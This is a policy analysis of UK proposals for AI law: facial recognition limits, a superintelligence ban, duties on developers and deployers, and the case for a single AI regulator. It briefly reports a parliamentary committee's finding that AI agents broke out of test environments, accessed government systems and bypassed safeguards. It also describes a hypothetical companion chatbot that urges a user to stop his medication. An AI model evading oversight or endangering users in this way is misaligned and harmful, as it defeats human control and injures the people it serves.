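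At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or notification requirements. They did not arrest the other 79. Many people would accept such stops for sex offenders, but they show that a watchlist can include people who are not wanted for a crime.

The main weakness in the plan is that its test for using live facial recognition would rule out very little, because officers in the centre of a large city could almost always believe that wanted people might be nearby. The EU's Act is much stricter. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The rape and kidnap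 suspects in Croydon could qualify under those rules, but a shoplifter would not. The announcement of 4 November mentioned neither a list of crimes nor approval by a court.

Accuracy also remained a problem in searches of stored images, as Lefley had told the committee. The Home Office said it had tested a new algorithm for these searches and found it highly accurate and free of bias, but police forces could not adopt it until 2027.

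TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported that civil liberties groups called live facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate". Better accuracy would not meet that objection, because the cameras would still scan everyone who walked past. The committee seems torn. It lists scanning people's faces in public without their consent as a harm, which covers all live facial recognition, but it would ban only inappropriate uses of biometric data. Ministers have clearly rejected the first position, but they could claim to have accepted the second, since they too would make some uses unlawful.

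### Systems that could escape human control

On 8 September, the day before the committee agreed its report, its chair, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, drafted the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and that it would be a "rogue power" inside British data centres.

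The government refused to support Sobel's bill. It said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to ask Burnham to back the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) names some of them. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Ministers gave their answer on Sobel's bill before the committee had published its own proposal, but they seem unlikely to answer the committee differently.

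A month later, Narayan told an audience at Imperial College that Britain was entering "the age of super intelligence", and that he wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". Burnham went further on 30 November. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes him as telling other nations that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

The committee's ban would turn that principle into law by making it illegal to develop a system that people could not control, so the disagreement is mainly about enforcement. Ministers also used to argue that people still disputed what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it, as they did in a Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief. That argument is difficult to repeat now that the minister for AI has announced the age of superintelligence.

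The problem of definition remains, though, and Parliament could approach it in at least three ways.

One option is to define the banned systems by ability. In *Superintelligent AI Debate*, Tarassenko (2026) recommended to his fellow peers a five-level scale from the AI company Google DeepMind, which starts with AI that matches an unskilled person and ends with AI that outperforms everyone. This is the easiest definition to apply because researchers can test for ability. But a very able system is not necessarily dangerous, since it could be better at chemistry than any chemist and still do only what people told it to do.

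Another way to define superintelligence is by the threat it poses. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines it as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can overpower, get round or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition describes what people fear much better. But nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, and a prosecutor might not have proof until it had done so.

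ControlAI's draft therefore also controls the steps that lead to such a system. Large suppliers of computing power could be required to record who uses it and why. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. The draft would ban research in which AI improves AI unless a person approves each important stage. Individuals who broke the main bans could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the system destroyed.

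The committee's wording, which combines the risk of widespread harm with the capacity to evade control, may cover more than members intended. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said AI agents had already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Someone could argue that the models behind those agents can evade human control, and their legality would then depend on how much harm counts as "widespread". An earlier proposal by Sobel avoids this problem by setting three conditions. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes systems that can compromise national security by themselves, escape human oversight and upset international stability.

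Controlling the earlier steps makes a ban enforceable, but it also affects useful work. A model that is good at breaking into computer systems is also good at finding the weaknesses that defenders need to repair, and government experts used frontier AI for this in their cyber hardening pilots. Under ControlAI's draft, a material improvement in a model's hacking skill would create a presumption that the developer had run a substantial risk of helping to build superintelligence. The developer could answer that it had taken reasonable care, but many developers would prefer not to do the work in Britain.

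The rule on AI research would probably have an immediate effect. Self quotes a letter to Burnham in which the AI Security Institute's leaders say that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models". Any company doing this in Britain would need a person to approve each stage. The approval could easily become a formality, as it often does when managers review automated decisions about staff.

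Opponents can also argue that a ban would delay benefits such as new medicines. Sobel accepts that AI promises great benefits, but thinks superintelligence is different because it would not be a tool people could use. His argument is persuasive if nobody can control such a system, since its owners could not rely on it to produce medicines. It is weaker for artificial general intelligence, which the committee also names, because people could well be able to control a system that matches them at most tasks.

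The AI Security Institute's letter gives the best reason not to wait for certainty. It says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and warns that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, though it describes the outlook as highly uncertain. This supports some legal power to stop a developer before it loses control, but not necessarily life sentences for work that might contribute to superintelligence. A ban in Britain alone would leave foreign developers free to continue, which is why Sobel and Burnham want an international agreement.

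### The bans ministers have made themselves

Ministers are willing to ban some uses of AI. In October, Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also loosened the rules on automated decisions, made it a crime to create, or ask someone to create, a realistic intimate image of an adult without that person's consent. The offence took effect in February 2026. Separate, older laws cover images of children.

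Unlike most of the committee's bans, this one makes it a crime to create a certain kind of picture without consent, whether with AI or with ordinary editing software. A court therefore does not have to decide what AI is or whether the use was "inappropriate". The ban also costs the economy almost nothing, because hardly any legitimate business needs to make such pictures.

Ministers also find it much easier to ban something that they and their allies do not want to do. The intimate-image offence applies mainly to individuals who abuse other people, while the committee's bans would apply to employers, technology companies and the government itself, including police forces that believe facial recognition helps them to catch rapists.

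Ministers also used the Crime and Policing Bill to outlaw AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse material, so someone can commit a crime by possessing such a tool, even before producing an image. They evidently accept that some AI systems are dangerous enough to ban in advance. The ban is therefore inconsistent with one possible defence of the government, that it bans proven harms while the committee wants to ban technologies.

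A ban on emotional inference at work would fit the government's pattern well. Parliament could define the ban in a clause or two, add it to an employment bill, and make exceptions for safety and medical uses. Few British companies would lose much. Ministers could adopt it without accepting a general AI Bill or changing their minds about facial recognition and superintelligence.

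## What developers and deployers should have to do

Most AI systems would stay legal under the committee's plan, but the organisations that build and use them would have duties that increased with the risk. They would have few duties for a shopping assistant, but would need permission in advance for a system that could seriously harm people's rights. The committee wants this mainly because developers can leave their customers responsible for faults that the customers could not have found.

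### Tiers, approval and due diligence

The committee would first sort AI systems into risk tiers, each with different legal obligations. Its examples of low-risk uses are planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks, according to Rijo. A system's tier would presumably depend more on its use than on its technology, because the same language model can be used to write a party invitation or to reject a job applicant.

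Under prior approval, nobody could supply or use a high-risk system until a public authority had agreed to it. British regulators rarely work this way with AI. Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom, the ICO and the equality commission have no power to approve or refuse new AI products in advance.

Data protection law comes closest, because an organisation must assess the risk before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it must consult the ICO, which can forbid the plan. Narayan did not mention this duty in February when Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which conditions organisations had to meet before using AI, although it would have been a better answer than the one he gave. But the duty falls on whoever decides how to use the data, usually the deployer.

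Due diligence would continue for as long as a company built, sold or used the system. It means looking for foreseeable harm, preventing it, and addressing any that still occurs. Under guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, a company writes its risk policy with help from workers and trade unions, and publishes it where appropriate. It also sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk based on how severe and likely the harm is. Crossing a threshold can trigger a closer investigation.

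A UN report on businesses that buy and use AI points out that companies already have a responsibility, under the UN's guiding principles, to respect human rights throughout a system's life. The committee wants a legally binding duty, which those principles do not impose.

Accounts differ on which systems the duty would cover. Rijo describes it as applying to high-risk systems, while the press notice from the Joint Committee on Human Rights describes it as applying to AI systems in general, wherever there could be an "unacceptable risk to human rights". The wider version would cover a dangerous system that nobody had classified as high-risk. It would also require the developer of a harmless app to check it enough to know that it was harmless.

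### How developers pass on liability

*Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation* (So, 2026) quotes the committee as saying that existing laws do not target whoever is best placed to spot and stop a risk. These laws mostly apply when someone uses a system, after the developer has chosen the training data and decided what to test.

Contracts also protect the developer. A software supplier's standard terms might make the customer responsible for using the product lawfully and limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. If an employer paid £20,000 a year for hiring software and lost £300,000 in discrimination claims because of it, it could recover at most £20,000. A small employer has little chance of negotiating better terms with a large technology company, and it usually can't examine the software before signing.

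Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a court can strike out an unreasonable exclusion of liability in a supplier's standard terms. But the employer would have to sue, and judges are often reluctant to release a business from terms it agreed to. The Act also gives little help if the contract is governed by foreign law, such as California's.

Louise Hooper, a human rights barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that American insurers were asking their regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. Developers may therefore be passing on an uninsured risk. If the customer is a government, taxpayers would pay. Hooper thought it "utterly inappropriate" for deployers to carry risks that began further up the chain and that nobody had properly explained to them.

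Even large public bodies have trouble inspecting the AI they buy. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE told the same hearing that police forces often rely on suppliers' marketing claims about reliability, because they have no central facility for testing AI on police data. She compared the duties she wanted with the law on knives, which covers makers and sellers as well as the people who carry them. It bans the manufacture of some types, restricts who can buy others, and punishes people who carry knives without good reason.

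There is still a good reason to keep some liability with deployers. An employer that knew it would never have to pay for a bad system would have no reason to choose carefully or to notice odd results. The committee's plan to grade duties by role allows for this.

Technology companies accept the general principle. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that "responsibility follows meaningful control", and that developers, deployers and platforms all had roles to play. This is close to the committee's own view. But a developer partly decides how much control it has. Rob Sherman of Meta told members that the company releases its models openly so that anyone can examine them, and compared this to a glass box. Open release helps experts find faults, but it also means that Meta cannot easily withdraw a model or see everything people do with it. On Microsoft's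 principle, a company could therefore reduce its responsibility by giving up control. A duty to check the model before release would prevent that.

### One job application under three sets of rules

Suppose a hotel chain buys software that ranks CVs. A small recruitment software firm built it by adapting a large developer's general-purpose model, using records of past hiring. The software marks people down for gaps in employment. The chain interviews the top 20 of 200 applicants, and a woman who spent two years at home with a baby is ranked 150th.

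Women take such breaks more often than men, so this could be indirect sex discrimination unless the hotel chain can justify it. All three companies may have contributed. The model may have learned from its training text to associate career gaps with weaker candidates, the software firm's hiring records may have reinforced that association, and the chain decided to read only 20 CVs.

The table compares what developers and deployers would each have to do. The committee has set out principles and left the details to a Bill and codes of practice, so the third column is an estimate of what those principles would mean here.

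| | UK law now | The committee's scheme | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Data protection duties where it controls personal data; otherwise mainly what its contracts require | Look for foreseeable harms in the model and tell the software firm about them | Give the software firm technical information; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks |
| **Software firm** | Data protection duties; liability for discrimination in limited cases | Get approval if hiring counts as high-risk; test the rankings for bias; explain their limits | Manage risks, check the training data, design for human oversight, assess its own compliance and register the product |
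| **Hotel chain** | Liability to applicants for discrimination; a data protection assessment; the four safeguards if no person is meaningfully involved | Check that the software suits the job, watch the results and tell applicants about it | Follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge, monitor the results, keep records and tell applicants |

Under present law, the applicant would sue the hotel chain. The software firm could be liable under the Equality Act if it knowingly helped the chain to discriminate, but a firm that never tested for bias could say it did not know. The applicant might also argue that the firm acted as the chain's agent. In July 2024, an American judge accepted a similar argument and let a rejected applicant continue his case against the software company Workday. Product liability law would not help, because it covers injury and damage to property but not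 a lost job.

Data protection law applies to the software firm more directly. In 2024 the ICO published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations. The ICO found that some suppliers had wrongly classed themselves as "processors", which only handle data on a customer's instructions and have fewer duties. This supports ministers' view that a regulator can already reach developers, but also the committee's view that some developers leave the responsibility to others.

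The committee's scheme would make the most difference to the software firm, which is the only one of the three that knows both how the ranking works and what it is for. The firm could run the same CV with and without a career gap and compare the scores. The model developer could test for general bias but probably doesn't know about the hotel chain, and the chain sees only the rankings.

A duty to carry out these checks would also simplify enforcement. Lord Murray of Blidworth pointed out in December that dividing liability along the chain could lead to very complex arguments about causation. A regulator enforcing due diligence could ask whether the software firm had tested for career gaps, without having to work out which company caused what share of the harm. An applicant seeking compensation would still have to deal with causation.

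The committee suggests European law as a starting point but would go further by requiring prior approval for high-risk systems. European law counts hiring software as high-risk but lets the supplier assess its own compliance. Hooper thought the European Act did "reasonably well" at setting out what producers and deployers must do and how they interact.

But the Act does not settle who pays compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make AI liability claims easier but withdrew it in 2025. Copying the Act would therefore leave much of the committee's complaint about contracts unanswered. A software firm could do all its checks and still use its contract to make the hotel chain pay for whatever the checks missed. Parliament could make such contract terms unenforceable when the supplier had failed in its own duties, though the committee's press notice does not suggest this.

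### When the European duties start

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates in May 2026:

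- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

Under this timetable, the software firm and the hotel chain would have another year before the duties in the table applied. Janis Wong of the Law Society had told the committee in December 2025 that companies were worried about the lack of standards and guidance, and about uncertainty over the Act in general.

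The committee should worry more about the delay than it seems to. Members want broad principles in an Act and the details in codes of practice, so a British law could have the same problem if its duties began before the codes were ready. The delay also means nobody yet knows how well the European duties work, what they cost, or whether they reduce discrimination. The simplest precaution would be to start each duty a fixed period after the relevant code appears.

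### Cost, uncertainty and delay

Developers and ministers have three main objections to rules of this kind. The duties could cost small firms too much, companies might not know which tier they are in, and organisations might be slower to adopt useful systems.

The Commission estimated in 2021 that its Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, or about 5% to 9% of the price in total. A study for the Commission found that a company with no quality management system might spend between €193,000 and €330,000 on setting one up. That expense would be minor for a large developer but could bankrupt a recruitment software start-up with five staff. The Commission's estimates may be low, because it was arguing for the law at the time.

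But most small firms would be using AI rather than building it. The hotel chain already has a legal duty not to discriminate, but it has little means of checking whether the software does. If the supplier had to test its product and share the results, the chain could do less work and have more confidence in the software. For companies like this, the scheme could cost less than complying properly with current law.

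The problem of unclear boundaries is harder to answer. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes AI in business, checked 106 systems against a draft of the European Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. The final text is more precise, but the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk. Wong told the committee that a definition of AI could be so broad that it covered older, low-risk software, or so technical that it soon stopped being useful.

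Codes of practice can clear up some of this, but they can also cause disputes. Microsoft signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, but Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the AI Act.

Slower adoption could be the largest cost, because it would affect the whole economy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could raise annual UK labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. The Conservative government argued in its 2023 white paper that onerous legal requirements could hold back innovation. Narayan's objection to static rules, which he repeated to the human rights committee in February, is a milder version of the same argument.

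Prior approval is the part of the scheme most likely to cause delay. Britain has about 1.4 million private businesses with employees. If only one in a hundred wanted to use AI in hiring, and each needed its own permission, the authority would receive 14,000 applications for that use alone. It would be far more sensible to approve each product once, for a stated purpose, and leave employers to follow the conditions. Updates would still be a problem, because the model under the hotel chain's software might change several times a year, and the authority would have to decide which changes were big enough to need a new approval.

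The committee responds to all these objections by calling for proportionate regulation. Its press notice says that legislation should not place "unjustified burdens on businesses". Sobel wants regulation to target the riskiest uses of AI. Microsoft asked for much the same thing, and Badanes added that people will not use a technology they do not trust. Wong said that regulation could encourage early adoption by giving companies legal certainty.

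Broad agreement that rules should be "proportionate" settles very little. Microsoft and the committee could both support proportionate rules and still disagree about whether CV-ranking software needs prior approval. The costs will depend on how many systems Parliament puts in the top tier, and the committee's case would be stronger if it had estimated that number.

Differences between countries' rules could add to the cost of compliance. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, technology companies told committee members that they would welcome more harmonised standards. Wong explained that the EU's AI Act already applies to British companies that supply AI in the EU or whose systems produce output used there. A similar British law would add little work for these companies, but a very different one would make them comply with two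 separate sets of rules.

### What ministers have said about developers

When Chakrabarti asked in February how the government managed risks at the design stage, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers were subject to existing data protection, human rights and equality law. As the committee complains, most of these laws bind the organisation that uses a system, so his answer mostly described the duties of deployers.

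He also said that people who suffered loss because of AI could seek compensation through contract and tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. The hotel chain has a contract with the software firm, but that contract may limit the firm's liability.

Lord Murray suggested to Narayan that private law and consumer protection were "blinking yellow rather than green" on the minister's dashboard. Narayan would not speak for his colleagues at the justice ministry but thought the government needed to keep "a very close eye" on the question.

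The clearest exception is child sexual abuse material, where Narayan confirmed that developers have a distinct criminal liability. So the government accepts that a developer can be responsible for what its model is able to do, at least when the harm is extreme. Ministers do not seem to have said whether they would accept a general duty for developers to prevent discrimination or breaches of privacy.

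Ministers do use contracts to protect the government itself. Narayan told members that departments buy software on standard contracts with strict mandatory clauses, and that a common framework covers privacy, security, fairness and the ability to audit a system. The hotel chain lacks a government department's power to demand such terms. If ministers think a careful buyer needs such information, it is hard to see why a smaller buyer should have to do without it.

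A second committee is now calling for a duty on developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and proposed a statutory duty to prevent harm. Its report is mainly about the most advanced models, so ministers could impose such a duty on a few large companies without covering recruitment software.

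### The forced-labour precedent

The human rights committee had already asked this government for mandatory due diligence in its July 2025 report on forced labour. Ministers replied by pointing to a review of business conduct, but they had announced that review in their trade strategy the month before the report, so it was not a concession to the committee. Citing the review let them avoid either accepting or rejecting a new duty.

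The law on forced labour shows what could happen if ministers accepted the committee's ideas on transparency but not on due diligence. Under the Modern Slavery Act 2015, businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. Similarly, a software firm with only a duty of disclosure could meet it by telling the hotel chain that it had never tested its product for bias.

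Due diligence would be easier for an AI developer than it is for an importer. The developer can test its own product, while the importer may have to investigate a factory on another continent whose owner does not want it inspected. Ministers who hesitated over forced labour because foreign suppliers are hard to check would have less reason to hesitate over AI developers. The hotel chain is more like the importer, because it depends on what its supplier is willing to reveal.

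Ministers did accept a narrower duty on forced labour in spring 2025. After MPs and peers raised concerns about solar panels from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, the government changed its bill on Great British Energy, a new state-owned company, to require the company to act against slavery in its supply chains. An equivalent for AI would require public bodies to check the AI systems they buy, building on the contracts departments already use. Software firms would have to test what they sold to the state. Private customers buying the same products might also benefit, but those buying other products would still depend on what their suppliers chose to tell them.

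## Whether Britain needs a single AI regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new AI-only regulator to enforce duties on developers. Britain already has at least 13 regulators whose work involves AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. None of the three that gave evidence to the committee asked for another, but one was badly short of money, and some harms were outside the powers of all three.

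### The regulator the committee wants

Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called in the committee's press notice for a single regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". The regulator would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements, track the harm AI does and hear the public's concerns. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that it would also oversee AI companies. In Rijo's interpretation, it could block a risky system or take one off the market.

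Withdrawing software is a stronger sanction than a fine, which a large developer can treat as a cost of doing business. But withdrawal also affects the developer's customers. If the regulator withdrew a council's benefits software, the council would still have to pay people the next day. Sir Desmond Swayne raised this problem with Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, at the Joint Committee on Human Rights' February hearing. Narayan assumed that a public body would need time to move to another system. The law would have to allow for that without letting every organisation claim that its software was too important to switch off.

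The committee also wants "strong sanctions" for organisations that damage human rights, but its press notice does not specify a maximum fine or mention criminal penalties.

An Act of Parliament would give the regulator some protection from ministers. They renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 and moved it to the Cabinet Office in 2026, both without legislation. They could not so easily do this to a statutory regulator. But an Act would not guarantee the regulator's funding. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had a statutory basis since 2006, and its budget has hardly changed since 2012.

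Sobel's wish for the regulator to set policy could also cause trouble. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament. For example, politicians should decide whether police may scan faces in a high street, and a regulator could decide how accurate the cameras must be. Both committees can have what they want if Parliament makes the main choices in the Act and the regulator works out the details in its codes.

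The press notice does not explain how the new body would share work with existing regulators. The committee probably wants it to work alongside them, since the committee also wants to strengthen data protection law, which already has its own regulator. But the word "single" could mean that the others would hand over their work on AI. If the regulators work alongside each other, the Bill would have to set out which one leads when a case concerns two of them, such as when hiring software both misuses personal data and discriminates.

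### The regulators Britain already has

The three regulators that appeared before the committee on 4 February 2026 have quite different powers.

| Regulator | What it covers | Strongest powers | A case involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)** | Personal data in every sector | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; orders to stop using data | In 2024, ordered Serco Leisure to stop checking staff attendance with face recognition and fingerprints |
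| **Ofcom** | Broadcasting, telecoms, post and online safety | For online safety, fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; court orders restricting access to a service | In 2025, fined the company behind an AI "nudify" site £50,000 for lacking age checks |
| **Equality and Human Rights Commission** | Equality law in Great Britain, and human rights mainly in England and Wales | Investigations, binding notices and court action, but no fines | Helped to fund the Uber Eats courier's discrimination claim |

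High maximum fines are of limited use against foreign companies. The ICO fined the American company Clearview AI about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it thought the ICO had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that decision only in October 2025. A new AI regulator would have the same difficulty, since most of the largest developers are foreign. Its power to keep a product out of Britain might therefore be more useful than its power to fine.

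Ofcom can already do something similar by asking a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this power had yet to be tested.

The ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They share knowledge and advise companies jointly, but the forum has no legal powers of its own. The Equality and Human Rights Commission is not a member, although it worked with the forum on one project about fairness in AI. When Sobel asked whether the membership had gaps, Breeze said four was "about right", partly because a larger group would be harder to coordinate. That may be true, but the current membership leaves out the regulator responsible for discrimination, one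 of the committee's three main concerns.

The AI Security Institute has no enforcement powers, but Breeze said Ofcom found the institute's work very helpful because Ofcom had no powers over the development of models. Ofcom therefore learns about these models partly from a body that depends on the developers' goodwill.

### What the regulators said about money

The Equality and Human Rights Commission made by far the strongest complaint about resources. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said ministers had set its budget at £17.1 million in 2012, which was then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. The budget had not changed since, though a small increase was expected in the coming year. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years, and said the commission had also taken on extra work, such as gender pay gap reporting.

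By Stephenson's figure, the commission would need about £26 million a year to regain its former spending power. The shortfall of about £9 million is less than the £11 million the Home Office put towards more facial recognition vans. Ministers had said they would discuss regulators' future needs before the spending review, but she said nobody had done so with the commission.

The other two regulators were more comfortable with their resources. Breeze called the pace of change Ofcom's biggest challenge but said Ofcom was "resourced to meet" it, with about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. These are large teams for a British regulator, but Ofcom estimates that the Online Safety Act covers 150,000 services, or about 2,500 for each AI specialist. William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk and innovation, said the ICO could always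 do more with more money but worked within what it had.

Computer Weekly's headline about a lack of resources is therefore accurate about the equality commission but not really about Ofcom. Stephenson's case for more money is persuasive, even though the heads of public bodies have an obvious interest in asking for larger budgets. Her figures are specific, and the commission helped an Uber Eats courier bring a claim that the courier could not otherwise have afforded to take to court.

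### Where their remits stop

Malcolm told the committee that the ICO had enough power to intervene when organisations got the basics wrong. The ICO was about to gain more powers, including one to make a company pay for an outside expert's report on how its system works. Stephenson said the commission's difficulty with biased AI had more to do with its capacity than its powers. These answers fit poorly with the committee's view that the law itself is inadequate.

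But each regulator was speaking mainly about its own field. Regulators are good judges of whether they can enforce existing laws, but they are less likely to notice harms that no law covers. Breeze first said he could not think of anything that fell outside the remits of all three regulators. He then mentioned AI chatbots and image generators, some of which are not clearly covered by the Online Safety Act. Later he said he knew of no British organisation that regulated disinformation that is legal. Malcolm accepted that questions remained about foundation models, and about how people could use their right to have data deleted when a model cannot delete it.

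Sobel also asked who regulates software that infers people's emotions, in a question that also covered AI agents. Malcolm answered only the part about AI agents, and neither of the other witnesses addressed the part about emotions.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Breeze explained that Parliament had chosen not to make Ofcom regulate legal content that might harm adults. A new regulator should not be able to reverse that decision by writing a code of practice, because giving an official body power over lawful speech is itself risky.

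Stephenson was more worried about fields where nobody checks AI closely. She thought health care was well regulated but social security was not. When HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, tried to find child benefit claimants who had left the country, 63% of the people it identified had not left permanently. Some had returned across the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flights. Computer Weekly reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, had also found gaps in 2023: nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, and many activities of central government had no direct regulator.

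### One harm between several regulators

Suppose a lonely man talks every evening to a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend. He complains that his antidepressants make him tired, and it encourages him to stop taking them. He stops suddenly and becomes seriously ill. Several regulators might take an interest:

- **Ofcom** might have no power over the app, because of the gap in the Online Safety Act that Narayan described in February.
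- **The ICO** could ask whether the company had handled his health data lawfully, but it does not regulate medical advice.
- **The medicines regulator** covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. That could include a therapy app, but probably not one sold as a friend.
- **The Competition and Markets Authority** could act if the company had misled its customers about the app.
- **The equality commission** would have no case unless the app discriminated.

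Five regulators could examine the app and find that it broke none of the laws they enforce. Breeze recognised part of this problem when he said regulators would need to work out whether a chatbot was for companionship or therapy.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has not solved the problem either. The Act lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by mid-October, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Even if they extended the Online Safety Act to this app, the man might still have no protection, because giving an adult bad advice about his medicine is not normally a crime.

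The man with the chatbot needs a change in the law, but a worker whose employer's software discriminates against her may not. The equality commission already has the power to investigate her employer. It may not have the staff to do so, and more money could help with that.

### More money and powers for existing regulators

Stephenson told the committee that the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work. The great advantage of this is speed, because ministers could raise the equality commission's budget without an Act, and its investigators could start work as soon as it hired them. Even Ofcom, already a large organisation, needed well over a year after the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023 before it could enforce the Act's first main duties.

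Laws that apply to every technology also cover harmful systems whether or not they count as AI. The child benefit mistakes came from incomplete travel records, and an ordinary program that compared two lists could have made them. An AI regulator might have had to prove that the program was AI before it could act, while the ICO would not. In February, Narayan could not remember whether the welfare department's discriminatory fraud algorithm was an AI model or an older statistical method, a difference that would not have mattered to the people it wrongly flagged.

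But this option keeps each regulator's current remit, so it would not help the man with the chatbot unless Parliament also extended one of those remits. It also leaves ministers to close each gap after someone finds it.

### A coordinating body with legal powers

Another possibility is a small central body that coordinates existing regulators. *An Ethical AI Future*, published by the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, proposes an independent statutory body to do this. It would also check that the sector regulators had enough resources, and find and fill gaps between them. The body could lead the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which could itself gain a statutory basis.

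In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation Now*, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes makes the best argument for something like a single AI regulator. He says that several regulators who know their own fields but not AI "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". He has proposed a bill to create an AI Authority, but it would largely coordinate other regulators and look for gaps in regulation.

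A central body might also stop companies from exploiting divisions between regulators. Computer Weekly quotes Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, as saying that regulators needed to share information and carry out compulsory audits so that technology companies could not go "forum shopping", or play one regulator off against another.

The idea has been around for years. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, says in its *AI follow up report* that most of the evidence it originally received was against an AI regulator. The committee thought existing regulators would instead need guidance from an independent body. According to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*, it recommended that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation take on this role and be given a statutory basis. The centre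 never got that basis, and the government later turned it into a unit of the science department.

That history is a good reason to insist that a coordinating body have legal powers. A body that could only give advice might notice the companion chatbot and ask the medicines regulator to deal with it, but the regulator could reply that it had no power to. The coordinating body would be useful in this case only if it could act itself or make ministers respond publicly to the gaps it found.

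The transcript shows that the three regulators were more cautious than Computer Weekly suggested when it reported that they favoured a coordinating body over a "super-regulator". Breeze said that if such a body existed, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson wanted ministers to help regulators work together but did not ask for a new body, and Malcolm did not answer the question about an AI regulator. Lord Alton invited all three to write to the committee with further thoughts.

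### A new AI regulator

The committee's proposal has support outside Parliament. ECNL asked the inquiry for a law covering all AI systems and an independent agency to continuously assess risks and guide developers. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) describes a similar plan from Open Rights Group, which three lawmakers supported. The watchdog would be independent of government and industry, adequately funded, and able to block AI systems and require audits.

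The best reason for a new regulator is that somebody should be able to examine a dangerous product before people use it. None of the regulators at the hearing can do that in general. Baroness Chakrabarti told them that nobody would dream of doing without a medicines regulator. Breeze thought the answer depended on whether AI was more like medicine or electricity, a general-purpose technology that Parliament leaves to regulators in each sector.

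A new regulator could make the company behind the companion app test how the app responds when users mention their medication. It could then require changes before release, or withdraw the app if the tests turned out to be poor. It would also give the man's family one place to complain. Stephenson said the Uber Eats courier had struggled to find a way to resolve his problem without going to court, and that people need to know whom to approach when a system fails.

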